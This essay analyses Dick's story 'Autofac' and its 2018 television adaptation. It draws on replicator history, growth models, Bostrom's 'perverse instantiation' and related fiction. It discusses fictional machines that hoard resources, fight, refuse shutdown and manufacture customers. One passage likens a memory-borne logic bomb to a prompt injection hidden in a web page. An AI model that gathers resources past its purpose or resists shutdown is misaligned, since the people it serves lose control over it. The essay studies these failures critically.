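GM's managers could close the Vanguard plant when nobody was buying the cars. The autofacs have no managers left, so how much they mine depends on the orders the Institute gave them, which begin with delivering goods to people. Making a truckload of clothes, razor blades and food takes metal, energy and machinery. The factory has nobody to buy these from, so it mines the raw materials itself.

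### Borders without a quota

The borders between the factories' territories determine where each factory can mine, but they don't limit the total the factories can take. Countries could likewise divide an ocean into fishing zones and still catch all its fish.

Several minerals have already run out, so every factory keeps search teams out looking for scraps. Judith feels that if she stamped hard enough she would fall into a factory tunnel. O'Neill calls the machines "raw material-tropic", by analogy with a phototropic plant, which grows toward light. They follow ore without checking whether more of it still does people any good.

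The borders also keep the factories from interfering with one another. Somebody asks what would happen if tunnels from two factories met. O'Neill says that normally they won't, then starts to wonder aloud what scarcity might change, but breaks off when the factory representative arrives. He has therefore begun to form his plan before the argument about milk starts.

### Repair and spare machines

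When the settlers attack the representative, O'Neill turns away and says they will "only teach it to build more defenses". The repair team's half-track releases small units, which slip between the struggling people and collect the wreck, including the stray parts. The replacement representative arrives quickly because it was already in the town with the search corps, so the network did not have to build one. Two more stand in the hall.

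The new representative also explains why smashing the old one harmed people. In Fandom's scan, it says that raw materials are dangerously low and that what remains should go into consumer goods. This is a reasonable argument, since a replacement representative uses metal that could have gone into pans or needles. But it depends on the saved metal reaching people as goods, because otherwise the same argument would protect a machine that helps nobody.

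The statement also sets a priority, with consumer goods ahead of other uses for scarce materials. The factories soon reverse it.

### Finding out what a factory lacks

O'Neill thinks the remark about raw materials reveals a weakness, and wonders aloud what the network is lowest on and what it would fight for. From the helicopter, he and Morrison watch an exploring crew from one factory meet a line of ore carts from another, which O'Neill can tell apart by the angle of their antenna vanes. The first machine to reach the carts veers slightly and goes on searching. Morrison had hoped for a collision, but O'Neill explains that the two crews are probably after different substances and that factory machines normally ignore each other.

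A fight needs two factories with adjoining territories that are short of the same material and reach it at about the same time. The settlers can't see into a factory's stores, so they pool their back-order slips and work backwards from the missing products to the missing ingredient. If a factory is late with drill bits, lamp filaments and magnets but delivers steel pans on time, steel can't be the problem and tungsten is a good guess. Perine warns that the method is risky, because complicated products may have several ingredients in common.

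The settlers use tungsten as bait for both the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories. To get it, they give up cutting tools and measuring devices that they would need to run a factory themselves. Morrison doubts the plan will work because he suspects that each factory has a machine on its bottom level that "sucks tungsten out of rock".

### The fight over the heap

The plan nearly fails. O'Neill has picked a spot equally far from both factories so that their machines will arrive together, but Pittsburgh's find the heap first. Ten minutes later its ore carts start hauling the tungsten away. Perine throws a rock at one, with no effect. The last pieces are being loaded when a Detroit machine shoots past the men and rams the leading cart. If it had come a few minutes later, the settlers would have lost their best tools to Pittsburgh for nothing.

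Both factories then bring up all the machines they can. The men pass convoys loaded with guns as they drive home, and see a factory representative, a machine built to ask questions about defective goods, going into action.

Dick's narration attributes the fight to "inflexible directives". The vehicles carry antennas, so more flexible factories in Detroit and Pittsburgh could have agreed to take half the heap each, and people in both territories would have been better off. Instead, the two factories scatter the tungsten, wreck their carts and use up metal on weapons. A single optimizer trying to supply people would have divided the heap, but each factory behaves as if its orders were to secure its own materials. Such orders do no harm to the other factories while borders keep them apart.

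The escalation is easier to explain than the first collision. Once Detroit arms its machines, Pittsburgh could lose the mines and assembly lines it needs to deliver goods, as well as the tungsten. Each factory then has a reason to arm because the other has, whatever happens to the heap. This doesn't explain why Kansas City, Atlanta and San Francisco join in, and O'Neill says only that Detroit and Pittsburgh are "lining up allies". Perhaps most factories already had a neighbour short of the same mineral, in which case a war might have started somewhere without the settlers' help.

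### "Until further notice"

When the men reach home, the Kansas City factory is brightly lit and Judith is holding a strip of metal foil that one of its cars dropped off. The foil lists the settlement's latest orders, including the goods that the factory's own analysis shows people need. The factory has stamped across the list that all shipments are suspended until further notice.

The factory has just printed the list of what people need, but it no longer acts on it. It used to gather materials so it could make deliveries, and now it gives up the deliveries to fight for materials.

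The factory's notice describes a delay, which could be reasonable, just as a shop that has run out of stock may close while the owner fetches more. If Kansas City needs its neighbours' metals to serve people for the next twenty years, a few bad weeks could be worth it. But a shopkeeper would turn back once the trip cost more than the stock was worth, and nothing in the story suggests that the factories make this kind of comparison. Thirteen months later they are still using metal and explosives against each other, and no truck has come. Later writers on AI argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources, but Dick's factories keep gathering them after this has stopped serving the goal.

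It also destroys the Kansas City factory. With the bomb from San Francisco overhead, the factory hesitates, then opens its door for the few scraps of metal in its last ore cart, and the bomb gets in. O'Neill's tungsten had worked on the Detroit and Pittsburgh factories in much the same way.

### What the settlers lost

Before the war between the factories, the settlers had radios and a helicopter. Afterwards they keep in touch by horse-drawn cart and telegraph key, and their situation is much closer to that of the squatters in the ruined town. When Perine says the squatters want to live that way, O'Neill asks whether the settlers want it too. He has forgotten the word he used to complain about the milk, and Judith has to remind him.

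The second half of the settlers' plan was to take over the factories and run them. Perine still thinks this can work, because the levels go down for miles. But the bombs used late in the factories' war were bigger than any used in the human war, and boring machines from Atlanta had already reached most of the deep levels. O'Neill and Morrison find the machinery fused into lumps, and they have no hoists to lift out anything worth saving.

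Nobody estimated beforehand how much the war would destroy, and much of the metal the settlers hoped to save is now scattered over the plain as scrap and slag.

### What comes out of the nozzle

To survive, the factories had been splitting into independent sections that were meant to rebuild the whole factory later. The sealed line under the Kansas City ruins is probably one of these sections, but it goes beyond repair by producing a new factory somewhere else.

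O'Neill and Morrison see only the start of this process. The nozzle turns a little between shots, and O'Neill concludes that it is scattering the pellets at random. The machinery in the pellet that split on the mountainside is too small to study without a microscope, and so far it has only started building a tiny rectangle of steel. Even the more advanced pellet has produced only a miniature factory, and the men don't see it reach full size, dig ore or make pellets of its own.

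The characters guess at the rest. Morrison supposes that pellets must be landing all over the Earth. O'Neill says "maybe" some reach escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the planet. Later summaries present O'Neill's guess as fact. For example, the history of self-reproducing machines in *From Idea to Reality* describes the seeds as "being launched into space".

The seeds also scatter at random, regardless of the borders that kept the old factories from fighting. If two seeds grow in the same valley, the new factories will need the same ore, and they could start fighting without the heap of tungsten that the settlers used to provoke the old ones. They might divide up the land as the old factories did, but they would need a way to draw borders, and the Institute is no longer there to draw them.

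### Von Neumann's two uses for a tape

Dick's ending depends on a machine being able to make a complete copy of itself, which once seemed doubtful even in principle. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), a NASA study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, collects the usual objections. One is that machines can only make machines simpler than themselves, as an assembly line can make cars but cars can't make an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a full description of itself to copy itself. Since the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

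By 1948, when he gave a lecture on the subject, the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how a machine could copy itself. According to *From Idea to Reality*, his design has a building unit, a copying unit, a control unit and a tape with a coded description of all three. The building unit reads the tape and makes the machinery it describes. The copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the new machine gets the duplicate. The tape doesn't have to describe itself because the machine copies it directly.

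Dick's factories run on tapes, as von Neumann's self-copying machine does. If their pellets worked the same way, the copying step would reproduce outdated orders as faithfully as useful ones, and the new factories would inherit the wartime stopping rule along with the construction plans.

How much Dick knew about John von Neumann's work on self-replicating machines is uncertain. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* (2013) suggests that von Neumann possibly influenced the story. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, think Dick had probably read the replication work because he had written about von Neumann's game theory, but that is thin evidence. They also note that only a few specialists knew the replication work before John Kemeny described it in *Scientific American* in 1955, and Dick's agent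 already had "Autofac" in October 1954. Dick could have arrived at the idea himself, as the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse apparently did. In a 1957 lecture, Zuse imagined engineers planting a tiny "germ-cell" that would grow into an industrial plant, and his notebooks show similar ideas from 1941 onward.

Von Neumann's machine could also do much less than an autofac. In his informal version, it sits in a "sea" of finished spare parts, picks them out one at a time and joins them together. He left out fuel and repair. Dick's factories start from ore and repair their own damage, so they resemble a proposal published eleven months after the story.

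### Moore's artificial plants

In October 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore suggested building self-reproducing machines that people could harvest for materials such as magnesium. These "artificial living plants" would sit on a seashore, extract materials from air, water and sand, refine them with solar energy, and assemble copies of themselves. According to Scientific American (1956), the machines might prove "more feasible than spaceships and more profitable". Moore thought developing them might take five to ten years and cost $50 million to $70 million if all went well.

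Moore asked why anyone would bother with this when an ordinary automatic factory would be simpler. His answer was growth. A factory turns out goods at a steady rate, while machines that copy themselves multiply. If each machine and its descendants take a time T to double in number, then one machine becomes

N = 2^(t/T)

machines after a time t. With a doubling time of one year, ten years gives 2^10, or 1,024 machines. Thirty years gives 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, which is the figure of "more than a billion" in Moore's article. If the first machine built one copy a year and the copies could not reproduce, there would be 31 machines after thirty years.

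Moore added that people could not let the plants reproduce indefinitely, because they would fill the oceans and continents. He proposed giving them a tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could harvest them. He also advised against letting the machines evolve, in case they developed undesirable characteristics. No one harvests the autofac seeds, and Dick mentions no limit on their numbers.

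Freitas and Gilbreath describe an artificial plant that extracts gold from seawater. It would multiply until gold was no longer scarce and the crop was worth very little, so they recommend fresh water as a better product. They also foresee the need for international controls and assigned areas for production and harvesting, roughly like the autofacs' territories.

### What stops the doubling

Growth of this kind uses up a finite supply abruptly. Suppose there is enough accessible ore for 2^30 machines, and the number of machines doubles every year, starting from one. After 27 years the machines have used only an eighth of the ore, and three years later they have used all of it. Twice as much ore would last one more year.

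The seeds complicate the formula because a factory scatters many of them and most may land in lakes or on bare rock. Say a factory releases 1,000 pellets before it dies. If one pellet in 500 grows into a factory that does the same, each generation is twice as large as the last. If only one in 2,000 succeeds, each generation is half the size of the last and the line dies out. Dick shows many pellets and one promising miniature, so his ending leaves either outcome open.

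A machine needs many different materials and can run out of one while it has plenty of the others, so total tonnage is seldom the whole problem. Engineers use the term closure for a self-copying factory's ability to obtain every material, make every part and carry out every assembly step it needs. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories had plenty of other metals, but without tungsten they lacked closure.

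Closure was a central concern of the NASA study that Freitas and Gilbreath edited, which a team of engineers and scientists carried out at the University of Santa Clara in the summer of 1980. The study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would mine lunar soil, make products and build copies of itself. If the machinery doubled every year and nothing limited its growth, 100 tons would become about 100,000 tons in ten years and 107 billion tons in thirty.

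The study began with a problem Dick's characters would have recognised, the depletion of easily reached ores on Earth. The NASA team also expected a lunar factory to exhaust the minerals around it eventually, and saw copying as a way to start again elsewhere without sending a construction crew. The main difference from Dick's story is that the team wanted people on Earth to be able to reprogram the factory by radio, so that each new copy could follow changes in what people wanted.

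Freitas and Gilbreath also retell a scenario by the physicist Freeman Dyson in which Congress licenses a rock-eating robot to multiply across the western deserts and generate electricity. Each robot must store a record of the original landscape at its site and restore it if the site is no longer used. The autofacs have no instruction to restore the land when they are no longer needed.

### Estimates from 2026

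Industrial robots hardly existed when Dick wrote "Autofac." Robotics Through Science Fiction dates the first, George Devol's Unimate, to the year after the story, and the first sale of a Unimate to 1961. Seventy years later, economists and engineers can estimate how fast a real industry of machines that make machines might grow.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. The calculation uses a method that also goes back to von Neumann and assumes that production methods stayed as they were in 2017. Output would double roughly every year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* instead allows industries to choose methods better suited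 to cheap machine labour, and its central estimate of the doubling time is four to eight months.

These are upper limits for an economy that has already reorganized around growth. Binder expects that, starting from today's factories, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Many economists expect much slower growth from AI. Binder replies that their forecasts amount to a prediction about technology, namely that full automation won't happen.

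Construction time is one of the stubborn limits. Suppose a set of machines can produce a times its own value in new machines each year, and new machines start work after a delay of L years. The growth rate g then satisfies

g × e^(gL) = a

and the doubling time is 0.693/g. If a is 0.8 and there is no delay, output doubles in about ten months. A delay of three months makes that about twelve, and a delay of two years makes it 22. With the two-year delay, machines that were twice as productive would still need about 15 months.

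Minerals matter less in these figures than they do in "Autofac". The technical appendices to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* allow for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needing two to three times as much equipment per ton when ore quality falls. That lengthens a doubling time of about ten and a half months by roughly a week. Oil is the exception, since reserves would be largely exhausted by the time the economy had grown fourfold. Dick's minerals run out, whereas in Binder's model they get more expensive and industry pays more or switches to something else. A reader of the post objected that this might not work for every metal, because getting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. By the same reasoning, Morrison's machine for sucking tungsten out of rock might cost more to run than its tungsten is worth.

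Present-day robot production is far from Binder's ceiling. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that the number was doubling every six months, though from a tiny base. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry making 570,000 units a year, was doubling about every eight years. The nearest bottleneck they found for humanoids was precision gear reducers, the parts that turn a motor's speed into enough force to move a limb. The world's supply would cover about 500,000 humanoids a year, enough for about five doublings, or two and a half years at the recent pace, though suppliers would expand in the meantime. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that build robots, so their figures describe the stage before self-copying begins.

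Binder's fastest-growing economy makes very little for people. It mostly makes machinery, materials, energy and factories, because it can't use consumer goods to grow. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months instead of every 12 or so, and the flow of goods to people would double at the same rate. Binder thinks countries and companies would probably reinvest most of their output anyway, to stay competitive with one another. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories in "Autofac" stopped their trucks for a similar reason.

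## The 2018 television version, in which the factory makes its own customers

The television version is about a factory that has plenty of goods but nobody left to send them to, whereas the factories in Dick's story stop serving people when metal runs short.

The television version of "Autofac" is an episode of *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, an anthology series made for Channel 4 in Britain and Amazon in the United States. Travis Beacham wrote the script and Peter Horton directed. Amazon released the whole series on January 12, 2018 (Prime Video lists January 11), with "Autofac" as the second episode. Channel 4 showed it eighth, on March 5, so reviewers give it different episode numbers.

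Beacham had a fairly free hand with the script. According to the Television Academy's *Losing Sleep Over Electric Dreams* (2018), executive producer Michael Dinner skipped the usual writers' room and asked a dozen writers to submit their own scripts. "Autofac" was the last of five episodes the crew shot around Chicago, and they had two to three weeks to prepare the factory, a six-foot drone and a spaceship interior.

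### The plot

TVmaze's *Autofac Recap* summarizes the episode scene by scene. Emily Zabriskie, played by Juno Temple, drives past a billboard for Autofac, which in this version is a company as well as a factory. A missile flies over her and hits the city she has just left. Then she wakes up in a ramshackle settlement, years after the war, where Autofac's drones still deliver crates of sneakers and other goods. The settlers have left ten years of deliveries unopened. They want the factory to stop because its pollution is creeping toward them and they can't travel more than a day without reaching a zone guarded by its weapons.

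Emily shoots down a drone, cuts out its processor and uses it to reach the company's old help desk. Perine, now a clergyman, suggests a nonsense word, so Emily reports the goods as "pizzled". The factory sends Alice (Janelle Monáe), an android that the company based on brain scans of Alice Fry, its original head of public relations. Alice refuses to shut anything down. Emily stuns her with a taser, and the next day Emily, Perine and Conrad Morrison fly to the factory in Alice's ship with salvaged nuclear warheads.

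A robot watchman cuts Perine's throat. Emily finds human bodies in plastic cylinders, then Conrad, whom the factory has taken apart into robotic components. Alice stuns her. When Emily wakes, her scalp is gone, exposing the machinery underneath. Alice explains that the war killed every human being, so Autofac manufactured new consumers and settled them in hundreds of pilot communities, each with its own Emily, Conrad and Perine. Emily's community doesn't consume, so the factory's sentries are already on their way to destroy it, and the factory is copying Emily's memory to find out what went wrong with her.

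Emily has been counting on this. She had kept dreaming about a woman who saw the world end, and had cut into her scalp to find out what she was. The factory had modelled her on the woman who built Autofac. She then hid destructive code in her memory and let the factory read it. The system shuts down, the sentries fall from the sky before they reach the settlement, and Emily walks home to her boyfriend, the librarian Avishai Hahn.

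Other accounts differ on the characters' names and on what happens to the warheads. The Tech's *The customer's always right*, a review in MIT's student newspaper, calls the heroine Emma, and a caption in the Television Academy article calls Monáe's character Alexis. The cast list on Apple TV's *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams* names them Emily and Alice. In *Natureza Programada* (2025), a Brazilian comparison of the story and the episode, Rocha and Cunha Junior write that the robots kill Conrad and Perine before either can set off a warhead. In the TVmaze recap, Conrad gets his warhead into place. In both accounts, the factory is stopped by Emily's code, not by a warhead.

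A more important disagreement is over whether Emily reprograms Alice. The Tech puts the word in quotation marks, while Mrs Giggles (2020), in *Autofac (2018)*, treats the reprogramming as a success. But in the recap, Emily admits that she would need years just to read Alice's code. She instead threatens to wipe Alice's drive and install the drone's software, then tells her friends that the reprogramming worked. Rocha and Cunha Junior also describe a threat. So Alice probably flies the raiders to the factory with her programming intact, and she may simply be returning a faulty product. On the way, she points out that she could already have destroyed them all.

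### How it differs from Dick's story

Dick's factory representative has to ask what "pizzled" means, but Alice has worked out before she arrives that the word means nothing and that the settlers only wanted to start a conversation. She understands their motives as well as their words, and she can follow an argument about pollution. Even so, the settlers can't persuade her. In the 1955 story, Morrison could tell himself that he was losing a semantic game to a machine that merely rearranged tapes, but his television namesake can't dismiss Alice that way.

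O'Neill at least learns the condition for the inoperative cycle, even if he can't meet it, but Alice gives the settlers no condition. She tells them that Autofac is there to provide, that guarding its supply lines is vital to providing, and that it isn't going anywhere. Guarding the zones is plainly an instrumental goal, and it now keeps the settlers from providing for themselves.

The settlers have no stopping rule to work on and no rival factory to provoke, so they try to blow the place up. Emily's real plan is closer to O'Neill's, which relied on the factories' demand for tungsten. She relies on the factory's attention to defective goods to get her memory into Autofac, much as a bomb got into the Kansas City factory along with some scrap metal.

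Emily's code also succeeds where O'Neill's definition of "pizzled" failed. It is a logic bomb, code that does nothing until a chosen condition sets it off. The factory reads her memory as information about a fault, and part of that information runs as a command. She has found an unintended way to give the factory instructions, much like someone who hides an order to a language model in a web page. The factory could have protected itself by examining her memory on an isolated computer.

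Dick's main characters are all alive at the end, though the pellets may bring the factories back. In the episode, every human being, including Conrad and Perine, died some twenty years before the plot starts. Reviewers still call the episode's ending the happier one. Louisa Mellor, in Den of Geek's *Philip K. Dick’s Electric Dreams episode 8 review*, thinks Dick's ending was more cynical about whether industrial production can be avoided. My Creative Ramblings' *Philip K. Dick’s Electric Dreams* welcomes a more hopeful ending to a story with such a bleak setting.

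The ending is happier if the androids count as people, as Emily believes, but it leaves out most of them. Unlike Emily's community, the others presumably used what Autofac sent, so they have lost their supplier overnight, as Dick's settlers did. Unless the androids can have children, Emily has also destroyed the only thing that could make more of them.

### Making the customers

The autofacs of 1955 never think of this. To see why a factory might, it helps to write down what it could be trying to do. Suppose there are N customers and each of them uses c crates of goods a year. The total is

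C = N × c

An ordinary company can raise c by advertising or cutting prices, but it has little control over N. According to Den of Geek, Autofac can make anything it has a blueprint for. Once it has blueprints for people, it can raise N by manufacturing them.

The factory has a reason to make its own customers only if the order it was following when the war ended was to keep customers consuming. In an empty world, it could follow that order by building androids to act as customers. If its order was instead to see that nobody went without goods, it would have nothing left to do, since there would be nobody to supply. The synopsis on Apple TV suggests the order was to keep customers consuming. It describes a factory that still runs on "the principles of consumerism", under which people consume in order to be happy and must lose their free will in order to keep consuming.

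Dick's network seems to follow something closer to the first order. It samples an area to find out what people there lack, so it would find no needs in an empty town. It might go on digging, because nobody would be left to meet the condition for stopping it, but it would have no use for a manufactured Perine. The Tech describes the story's factories as creating needs and the episode's factory as creating consumers. That is not quite fair to the story, where people need most of what the trucks bring.

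The second order also explains why the factory sends its sentries. If it replaces 500 androids in a settlement who open nothing with 500 who each open a crate a week, 26,000 more crates are opened each year. The replacements require only some raw material, part of which the factory can recover from the old models. The gain would be the same if the original 500 were human. In Beacham's script the war kills everyone first, so the episode doesn't have to show what Autofac would do with living people who refused its goods while it had androids in storage that would accept them.

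Robin Murphy blames unsold cars for the closing of GM's Vanguard plant. The Autofac of the 2018 television version deals with a lack of customers by manufacturing them. Machines that use up surplus goods were not new to fiction. Frederik Pohl had robots doing this in a 1954 *Galaxy* story, though his robots, unlike Autofac's customers, knew that they were robots.

Autofac hides from its consumers that they are androids, and it makes them far more elaborate than the calculation requires. A machine that opened crates and burned the contents would raise consumption much more easily than Emily does. Perhaps the factory's instructions define a customer as something with a human mind, or perhaps brain scans were the only pattern it had. But the more closely the androids resemble people, the more likely they are to tire of the sneakers it sends, and Emily is a copy of the one person who knew how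 to break the factory.

### Does "perverse instantiation" fit?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also imagined the paperclip maximizer, uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine satisfying its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In his examples, a machine with the goal of making us smile paralyses our facial muscles so that we smile constantly, and one with the goal of making us happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom argues that such a machine may know its designers wanted something else and still pursue the goal they gave it, because that goal doesn't include doing what they meant.

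Autofac has to serve customers, so it builds them, which looks like a textbook case of runaway production. Alice tells Emily, in front of the cylinders, that Autofac has already succeeded. The machine understands people well enough to imitate them, so it can hardly be confused about what a customer used to be.

The definition also requires that the designers would object, and the episode comes unusually close to showing what the designer would think. Emily has the inventor's mind, or a copy of it, and she destroys the factory when she sees what it has done. This is decent evidence but not conclusive, because Emily has lived a different life from the inventor's and the factory is about to kill her neighbours. The inventor, watching humanity die, might have been glad that something like it would carry on.

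The label fits less well in two ways. First, in Bostrom's examples, the intended way of meeting the goal is still available. The machine could amuse people, but it paralyses their faces into smiles because this works better. Autofac has no people left, so it can't do what its inventor presumably wanted, and it makes new customers instead of shutting down. Second, the inventor's mistake was to leave out what the factory should do in that case. An order to shut down when there was nobody to serve would have been enough.

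The other difficulty is that the result has some value. A person with electrodes in the brain has lost almost everything that made happiness worth wanting, but the androids fall in love and argue in council meetings, and Avishai collects books to help rebuild the world. If they are people, then the worst thing Autofac does is treat them as stock, building them to consume and scrapping the ones that don't. Bostrom discusses harm to minds that a machine creates for its own purposes as a separate danger, "mind crime". He is mainly concerned with simulated minds inside a computer, but the androids' case is similar.

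Perverse instantiation describes the making of the consumers fairly well, but their destruction belongs in another category. The term fits Dick's story less well, because the network there did more or less what the Institute intended and then failed to stop.

### The critics, and Amazon

Mellor, who reviewed the episode for Den of Geek, thought it one of the better ones in the series, a fast action story with a couple of good twists. Mellor was less keen on the imagery, which borrows from *Blade Runner* and *Westworld* and comes close to pastiche. Mellor also praised Beacham for giving the engineering work to Emily and the role of worried lover to Avishai, whereas the only woman in Dick's story, Judith, is "nowhere near any of the action". That is a little unfair, since Judith is present when the bomb goes into the Kansas City factory, though she does very little.

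Mrs Giggles called the episode probably the best so far, mostly because of Temple and Monáe, but would have cut the final reunion because it spoils the scene before it. My Creative Ramblings said the twist felt like something Dick might have written.

The roboticist Robin Murphy strongly disagreed. In a post on Robotics Through Science Fiction, Murphy advises people to read the story, then "build a PUMA robot to dismantle" the television version (the PUMA is an industrial robot arm from the 1970s). Murphy likes the story's machines because most of them are shaped for their work, and found the episode a boring jumble of humanoid robots and personal quarrels. Murphy also objects that Dick's stories usually end with things getting worse.

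The complaint about humanoids is reasonable for the watchman, which could have been any shape, but not for the settlers, because consumers who are supposed to believe they are human have to look human. Murphy's criticism of the story, that the factories ignore an excess of supply over demand, fits the episode much better, since the episode shows ten years of unopened crates.

Nearly everyone mentioned Amazon. The Television Academy article describes the plot as a riff on an Amazon-like business, and Mellor liked most that Amazon's own streaming service had paid for the episode. Charles Mudede, in the Seattle newspaper The Stranger, compared the drones with Prime Air, Amazon's drone delivery scheme, and noted that in the episode's world clean water is scarce and sneakers are easy to get.

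The factory resembles Amazon most on the surface, in its drones and the help desk where Emily can track a shipment or place an order. Amazon sends people what they have ordered and paid for, and they can stop the parcels by no longer ordering, but Beacham's settlers cannot stop theirs. A better comparison may be with Amazon's efforts to make people want more, which is the c in the formula above.

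Mudede points out that only a copy of Autofac's founder can bring it down, so "only a Jeff Bezos can destroy a Jeff Bezos", and suspects that this is why Amazon was willing to sell the episode. There is no evidence for that. Dinner took the series to Sony, and Amazon bought the American rights in February 2017, after Channel 4 had committed to it. Still, ordinary settlers in the episode can do nothing except carry warheads that make no difference, whereas in the story several settlements work together against the factories.

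### The factory as a market and as a corporation

For Mudede, the robots stand for capitalism. In this account, wages, prices and factory time are abstractions, but they are real enough that a person who can't sell their labour goes hungry. In "Autofac", on this reading, the system keeps running when nobody needs it and people could get what they need by older means. Mudede is writing about the episode and interprets the story in light of it.

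The reading suits the episode, in which the goods are junk and the settlers live without them. It suits the story much less, because there the older means are a few acres of wheat, and people go hungry. It also fits poorly with how both versions treat wages. Nobody works for the autofacs, and they feed people who have nothing to sell, which is close to the opposite of the arrangement Mudede describes.

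As support, Mudede quotes a line about machines that cut the ground out from under people, presenting it as the story's opening. But the narrative opens with three tense men waiting, as Rocha and Cunha Junior quote it in Portuguese. The line Mudede quotes sounds like the teaser that magazines used to print above a story. If so, an editor probably wrote it, perhaps Gold.

Jordan Belor, a legal scholar in Australia, has written about Autofac as a corporation. Routledge lists Belor's chapter as *Merging AI technology with the corporate form*, in the 2024 collection *Science Fiction as Legal Imaginary*. The title refers only to "Autofac", which could mean either version, but Belor's doctoral thesis, *Cultural Legalities of the Corporation in Science Fiction* (2026), names the 2018 adaptation as one of its four texts, beside *WandaVision*, *Altered Carbon* and *Ready Player One*. Belor's argument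 also depends on a company that produces its own consumers, so it would make little sense for the story.

Belor writes about the debate over what companies are for. Reformers want them to balance profit against the interests of workers, customers and others. Belor thinks the episode goes beyond a complaint about profit to criticise the corporate form itself, the legal device that lets an organisation own things, make contracts and outlive its founders. The chapter uses biopolitics, a term associated with the French philosopher Michel Foucault for power that works by managing how whole populations live. Autofac produces the population it sells to and watches how it behaves.

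Legal personhood, the status that lets someone hold rights and make agreements, normally brings people under the protection of the law. According to Belor, Autofac's consumers have it only in a hollow form, since they exist to consume, and any who deviate fall outside the law altogether. In the plot, this happens when Emily's neighbours go from customers to defects and the sentries set out. Belor argues that owning data makes all this possible. The episode supports this, as the factory builds people from brain scans and copies Emily's memory to look for her fault, though that copy also leads to the factory's downfall.

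What Autofac gets from its customers is less clear. Belor writes of life being steered toward value, but nobody in the plot seems to pay, so the company is using metal and energy to supply people who give it nothing except their consumption. Real companies sometimes pursue a measure that no longer tracks profit, such as deliveries or active users, but only until the money runs out. Autofac has its own mines and machines, so it doesn't face that limit.

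People can also end a real corporation without blowing it up. Its shareholders can vote to wind it up, its creditors can force it into bankruptcy, and a court can dissolve it. Each of these requires a living person with the standing to act, and when the episode starts, no such person has existed for about twenty years.

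## Other fiction about production that cannot be stopped

Shareholders, creditors and courts can end a real company because they know the procedure and have the legal standing to use it. In many stories, production continues because the characters lack either the knowledge or the authority to stop it. The best-known example, the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, is much older than the automatic factory. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch bathwater and does not know how to make it stop.

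### Forgotten commands

The German poet Johann Wolfgang von Goethe wrote "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" in 1797 and published it the next year, according to BookBrainz's *Der Zauberlehrling (Goethe ballad)*. While his master is out, an apprentice uses magic to make an old broom stand on two legs and fetch water from the river for a bath. By the broom's second trip, the tub and every basin are filling up. The apprentice tells it to stand still, then realises he has forgotten the word needed to turn it back into an ordinary broom.

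In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot stop it. He splits the broom with a hatchet, and both halves get up and go for water. The hall and the steps are flooding when the master comes home and sends the brooms into the corner.

The German text of Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling* puts a purpose into the apprentice's order. The broom is to walk "zum Zwecke", for the purpose, that water should flow into the bath. This has no effect on the broom, which carries on after the bath is full. The word comes back at the end, when the master tells the brooms that only he calls them up as spirits "zu seinem Zwecke", for his own purpose. (Richard Stokes's English translation leaves the second phrase out.)

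The master's claim isn't quite right, since the broom has just obeyed the apprentice. Anyone who has overheard the words can start it, and the apprentice believes that the other word would stop it. Many workplaces do the opposite. A factory may let only trained staff start a press but let anybody nearby hit the emergency stop. That would suit the broom, because nobody suffers if a bath stays empty for an hour, but it would have suited the autofacs less well during the war.

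The apprentice in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" could also have tested the word that stops the broom after its first step, when forgetting it would have left him with a wet floor at most. The poem ends happily because the sorcerer, the one person who still knows the word, is out only for the day.

In *Blame!*, a manga by Tsutomu Nihei that began in the late 1990s, machines called Builders keep extending an enormous City, whether or not anyone can live in it. People once directed them through a computer network that recognised its users by a genetic marker, the Net Terminal Gene. The population has lost the gene, so the network no longer accepts anyone's orders. The hero, Killy, searches level after level for someone who still has it, and the manga ends without anyone regaining control of the construction.

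A lost gene is harder to remedy than a forgotten word. The apprentice might have remembered the word or found it in a book, and O'Neill hopes to rediscover the autofacs' signals by experiment. The people of the City may know exactly what they want to order, but experiment would not help them, because the system's authorization check still works as designed and everyone now fails it. A security force called the Safeguard also kills people who lack the gene, so a system meant to keep out intruders treats the whole population as intruders.

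### Goods that people have to use up

Frederik Pohl's novella "The Midas Plague" came out in *Galaxy* in April 1954, six months before Dick's agent received "Autofac". Its characters have the opposite problem from Dick's settlers, because robots make far more than anybody wants.

The library e-book service OverDrive credits the premise of Pohl's story to Horace Gold, the editor whose changes to stories so annoyed Dick. Gold had offered the idea to almost all his regular contributors, who refused it because they found it completely implausible. Pohl told him the same thing but eventually wrote the story. Gold's suggestion to Pohl is the only documented influence among the works compared here.

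The objections are understandable. Interweave Consulting's *Rent Seeking in SF* (2025) points out that in a market, a mass of unwanted goods would lead to falling prices, idle plants and bankruptcies. A market therefore stops the production of goods nobody wants, which is why General Motors' Vanguard plant closed, if Robin Murphy's account is right.

Pohl's government has disabled this rule. According to Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1954* (2018), consumption is mandatory and a Ration Board enforces it. The government issues ration stamps that oblige people to consume, and penalizes anyone who falls behind with more stamps, according to EBSCO's *Midas World by Frederik Pohl*. The poorest have to consume the most, while the rich are free to live simply. Morey Fry has married a woman from a higher class who isn't used to consuming so much. The couple stuff themselves with food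 and break the law by throwing away things they have hardly used.

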